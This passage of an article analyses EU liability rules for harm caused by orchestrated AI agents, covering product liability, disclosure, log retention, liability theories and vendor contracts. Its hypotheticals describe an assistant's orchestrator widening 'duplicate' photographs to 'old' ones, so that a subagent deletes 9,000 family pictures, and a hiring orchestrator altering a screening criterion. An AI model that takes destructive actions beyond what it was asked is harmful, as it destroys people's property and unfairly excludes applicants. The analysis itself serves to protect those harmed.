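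A hypothetical case illustrates what the Directive does cover. In February 2027 a consumer buys a personal assistant that has just gone on sale, in which an orchestrator directs subagents for email, calendar and files. In May the consumer asks it to delete duplicate photographs, but the orchestrator tells the file subagent to delete "old photographs", and the subagent deletes 9,000 family pictures. The consumer has no backup. A data recovery firm charges €800 and recovers half of the pictures.

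1. The consumer identifies a defendant. The company that sells the assistant under its own name is the manufacturer. If it is based outside the EU, the consumer can also sue its importer or authorised representative, or failing those a fulfilment service provider, meaning a company that handles storage, packing or dispatch.

2. The consumer shows a covered harm. Family photographs qualify. Pictures that the consumer also used for work probably wouldn't, although a laptop used for both work and private life would. The €800 is a material loss, and whether the consumer can also claim for the distress depends on national law.

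3. The consumer asks the court to order disclosure. The claim has to be plausible, which a screenshot of the request and an empty folder should establish. The manufacturer must then hand over the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present it in an understandable form, so sending 5,000 raw log entries may not be enough.

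4. The consumer has to prove that the assistant was defective, meaning that it didn't offer the safety people are entitled to expect. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Deleting unique pictures after a request to delete duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction. If the consumer had typed "tidy up my photographs", the manufacturer would have more to argue about.

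5. The court presumes causation once the consumer has established a defect and the harm is typical of it, as lost files are for software that deletes the wrong ones.

If these presumptions don't apply, the Directive provides another for cases that are excessively difficult to prove for technical or scientific reasons. The consumer then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of the presumptions, and the full trace would be the obvious evidence to use.

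The manufacturer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude that defence. Manufacturers normally aren't liable for defects that arise after the product goes on sale, but this exception doesn't cover software and updates under their control. The manufacturer is therefore still responsible for an assistant that was harmless in February but became dangerous after an April update.

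The company that supplied the language model may also be liable, if its model was a defective component that made the assistant defective. The consumer could then recover the full €800 from either company and leave them to divide the cost. The model supplier could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the assistant's design or in the instructions the manufacturer gave the supplier. Whether a prompt counts as such an instruction is an open question. Both sides would rely mainly on the saved text of the prompt and the model's reply.

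A business that builds agents only for itself may still fall under the new rules. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the Directive also covers products first put into service in a business. Januschewsky, who builds software with an AI coding tool, may therefore be too optimistic in expecting the rules not to cover tools used only internally.

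### When the new rules start, and where

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December in the original text. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so the consumer would have a weaker claim if the assistant had gone on sale in 2025, unless a later change was substantial enough to make it a new product.

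Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken only initial steps. It knew of no movement in the other five. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and Nicolas (2026) confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria's government had consulted on a draft but not yet sent a bill to parliament.

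A state's delay in putting the Directive into national law affects consumers directly, because nobody can enforce an EU directive itself against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law to fit the Directive where they can. Otherwise, the consumer may have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

### What claimants lost in 2025

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, such as negligence, over harm caused by AI systems. Someone with a plausible claim could have asked a court to order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before suing. If a defendant refused to comply with the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases the court would also have presumed that the breach had caused the system's output.

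When the Commission presented the proposal, it used discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. For Applicant 217, losing the proposal mainly affects a claim against the vendor. The employer already has to disprove discrimination under equality law, but someone suing the vendor for negligence now depends on national rules to obtain the orchestrator's instruction and prove what it caused.

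The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Kokalari's reply doesn't deal with compensation. The AI Act lets authorities fine a vendor, but a fine doesn't pay Applicant 217. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system, a difficulty that remains whether or not the proposal comes back.

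### Six months of logs and three years to sue

Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant has three years to sue from the date they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company that can be held liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear.

A company that keeps its logs for six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, would be without them for the last 30 of those 36 months. The photograph assistant isn't high-risk, so the AI Act sets no minimum for its logs. Discrimination claims follow national time limits, some as short as a few months. A short limit makes it more likely that the logs still exist when the claim is brought, but it helps less where the limit starts only when the applicant learns of the discrimination.

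Losing the evidence for a point usually hurts whoever has the burden of proving it. Suppose the vendor had deleted the orchestrator's instruction before Applicant 217 complained, and the assistant's manufacturer had deleted its logs.

| Claim | Point the lost record would have settled | Who suffers most from the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant 217 against the employer, for discrimination | What criterion the system applied, and whether it was justified | Employer |
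| Applicant 217 against the vendor, for negligence | What the vendor's system did wrong | Applicant 217 |
| Employer against the vendor, under their contract | That the orchestrator altered the request | Employer |
| Consumer against the assistant's manufacturer | Whether the assistant was defective | Consumer, unless the court presumes a defect |

The employer is in the worst position. It could lose a case against Applicant 217 because it can't explain the rejection, and then lose one against the vendor because it can't prove where the criterion came from.

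The consumer's position depends on how courts read the Directive, which is unsettled. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A manufacturer that deleted its logs on schedule, before anyone complained, can argue that it had nothing to disclose. The consumer can reply that accepting this argument would reward manufacturers for keeping logs only briefly. On the wording, the manufacturer has the better argument, so the consumer would do well to rely on the obvious malfunction. The manufacturer's position is weaker if it deleted the logs after a complaint, because courts have long been willing to draw conclusions against a party that destroys evidence it knows someone will need.

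A 2019 expert group report for the European Commission, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, proposed a clearer rule. Producers would have to build in logging where it was typically essential for establishing what went wrong. If a log was missing, or the victim couldn't get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log should have helped to prove. The EU has not adopted this as a general rule.

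### Do good logs mainly help the other side?

Some company lawyers will prefer to record less. That preference is reasonable where the burden of proof stays with the claimant, as in negligence. A complete trace can also lead to claims that wouldn't otherwise be made. If the vendor's logs show that the orchestrator made the same change for other employers, many more people may learn that they have a case.

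But keeping no log doesn't hide the harm. The consumer knows the photographs are gone, and the employer's database still contains 360 rejections. The explanation is lost, and the employer needs it more than Applicant 217 does. A log can also clear a company. If the trace showed that the scoring subagent had used the recruiter's words and rejected Applicant 217 for having only three years' experience, the employer could end the case quickly. So a vendor that applicants find hard to sue has reason to worry that its logs will incriminate it, but an employer mostly doesn't. Because their interests differ, an employer shouldn't let the vendor decide how long to keep the logs.

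Companies can withhold some of their own analysis as privileged. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* describes an order of 29 May 2026 in the Workday case. The court refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, which was privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Relying on this order to withhold ordinary logs would be risky, because software makes those records automatically while screening applicants, whether or not a lawyer asks for them. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries don't give communications with in-house lawyers the protection that American companies expect.

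### Deployer, operator or every supplier

Scholars disagree about who should pay when several companies' software contributes to a harm. One approach starts with the business that chose to use the agent. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that a company shouldn't owe less care because it replaced a human agent with an AI one. On that view, the employer is liable for the screening much as it would be for a careless recruiter. This helps Applicant 217, who knows the employer's name and may never have heard of the vendor. The weakness of this approach is that the employer couldn't see or correct the orchestrator.

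The 2019 expert group gave more weight to control. For technology that can typically cause significant harm, such as vehicles in public places, it proposed strict liability for the operator. It distinguished the "frontend" operator, who decides on and benefits from the use, from the "backend" operator, who continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. If both exist, the one with more control over the risk should be liable. The group had physical dangers in mind, so it wouldn't have applied this to hiring software. The control test still fits an orchestrated system well, and in the recruitment case it points to the vendor.

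It can be hard to tell who had control, though. The vendor wrote the orchestrator's standing instructions, the employer's managers may have supplied its stored preferences, and the model company trained the model that interpreted both. For cases like this, the expert group proposed making each company that supplied part of one "commercial and technological unit" liable for the whole amount if the victim can show that some part caused the harm but not which. The companies would then have to investigate their own systems to work out how much each owes. But a careful supplier may have to pay for a careless one, particularly if the careless one has no money.

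In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Beckers and Teubner propose a different liability rule for each of three situations. When a person or company delegates a task to an autonomous system, they should be liable for its wrongful decisions as an employer is for those of its staff. When people and software work so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions, the enterprise behind them should be collectively liable. When machines are so widely interconnected that no responsible party can be found, Beckers and Teubner propose a fund paid for by the industry. Applicant 217's case seems to fall under delegation, because the trace shows which agent changed the words.

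A sensible arrangement for hiring would let the applicant sue either the employer or the vendor for the full amount, and let whichever company pays recover a share from the other based on how much control each had. The applicant wouldn't have to understand the system, but the companies would still need a trace to divide the cost fairly.

All these theories assign responsibility to companies, but in practice the blame may fall on the recruiter. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its maker. After one of Uber's test vehicles killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

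The recruiter is less to blame than that driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, because the recruiter's screen didn't show the altered criterion or the 360 rejections. An applicant would normally sue the employer rather than the recruiter, but the employer might still discipline the recruiter based on a log entry that reads "approved". A fairer record would also include what the screen displayed, how many vacancies the recruiter had to handle that day, and whether they had the authority and training to stop the system. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the employer can't show that it did this, the 90-second approval is stronger evidence against the employer than against the recruiter.

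### What a contract can and can't settle

The employer and the vendor can avoid much of the uncertainty between them by dealing with it before anything goes wrong. Reed Smith advises companies to review what their contracts say about indemnity and recourse, who is responsible for safety and security updates, and who must provide the information needed to defend a claim. For the recruitment system, the employer could make its terms on logs more specific and add other terms.

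- **Log access.** The vendor exports the instructions for a named vacancy within five working days, with the versions and stored preferences in use.
- **Retention.** The vendor keeps those instructions until the longest relevant time limit for claims has passed.
- **Cooperation.** The vendor makes its engineers available, preserves the old configuration for reruns, and obtains the same help from the model company.
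- **Indemnity.** The vendor repays compensation and legal costs that result from a criterion the recruiter didn't set.
- **Missing records.** If the vendor can't produce an instruction, both companies treat the vendor's system as the source of the change.

The term on missing records addresses the employer's worst problem because it would make the vendor pay for gaps in its own records. A vendor may refuse the term or accept it only with a cap on what it pays. The cap matters as much as the term itself, since a low one can leave the employer with most of the loss. If courts awarded €5,000 to each of the 48 excluded applicants, the total would be €240,000. An indemnity capped at one year's fees (€60,000) would leave the employer to pay €180,000.

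Applicant 217 never signed this contract, so its terms can't reduce what the employer owes under equality law. The consumer with the missing photographs did accept the assistant's terms of service, but the Product Liability Directive forbids any contract term that limits or excludes the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. A term limiting liability for lost money might be enforceable, since the Directive doesn't cover that harm, though consumer law can invalidate it if it's unfair.

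An indemnity also protects the employer only to the extent that the vendor can pay. If the vendor went bankrupt in 2029, the employer would still owe the applicants the full €240,000. The instructions could also be lost if the vendor's servers were shut down, so the employer should export them to its own storage after each vacancy closes.
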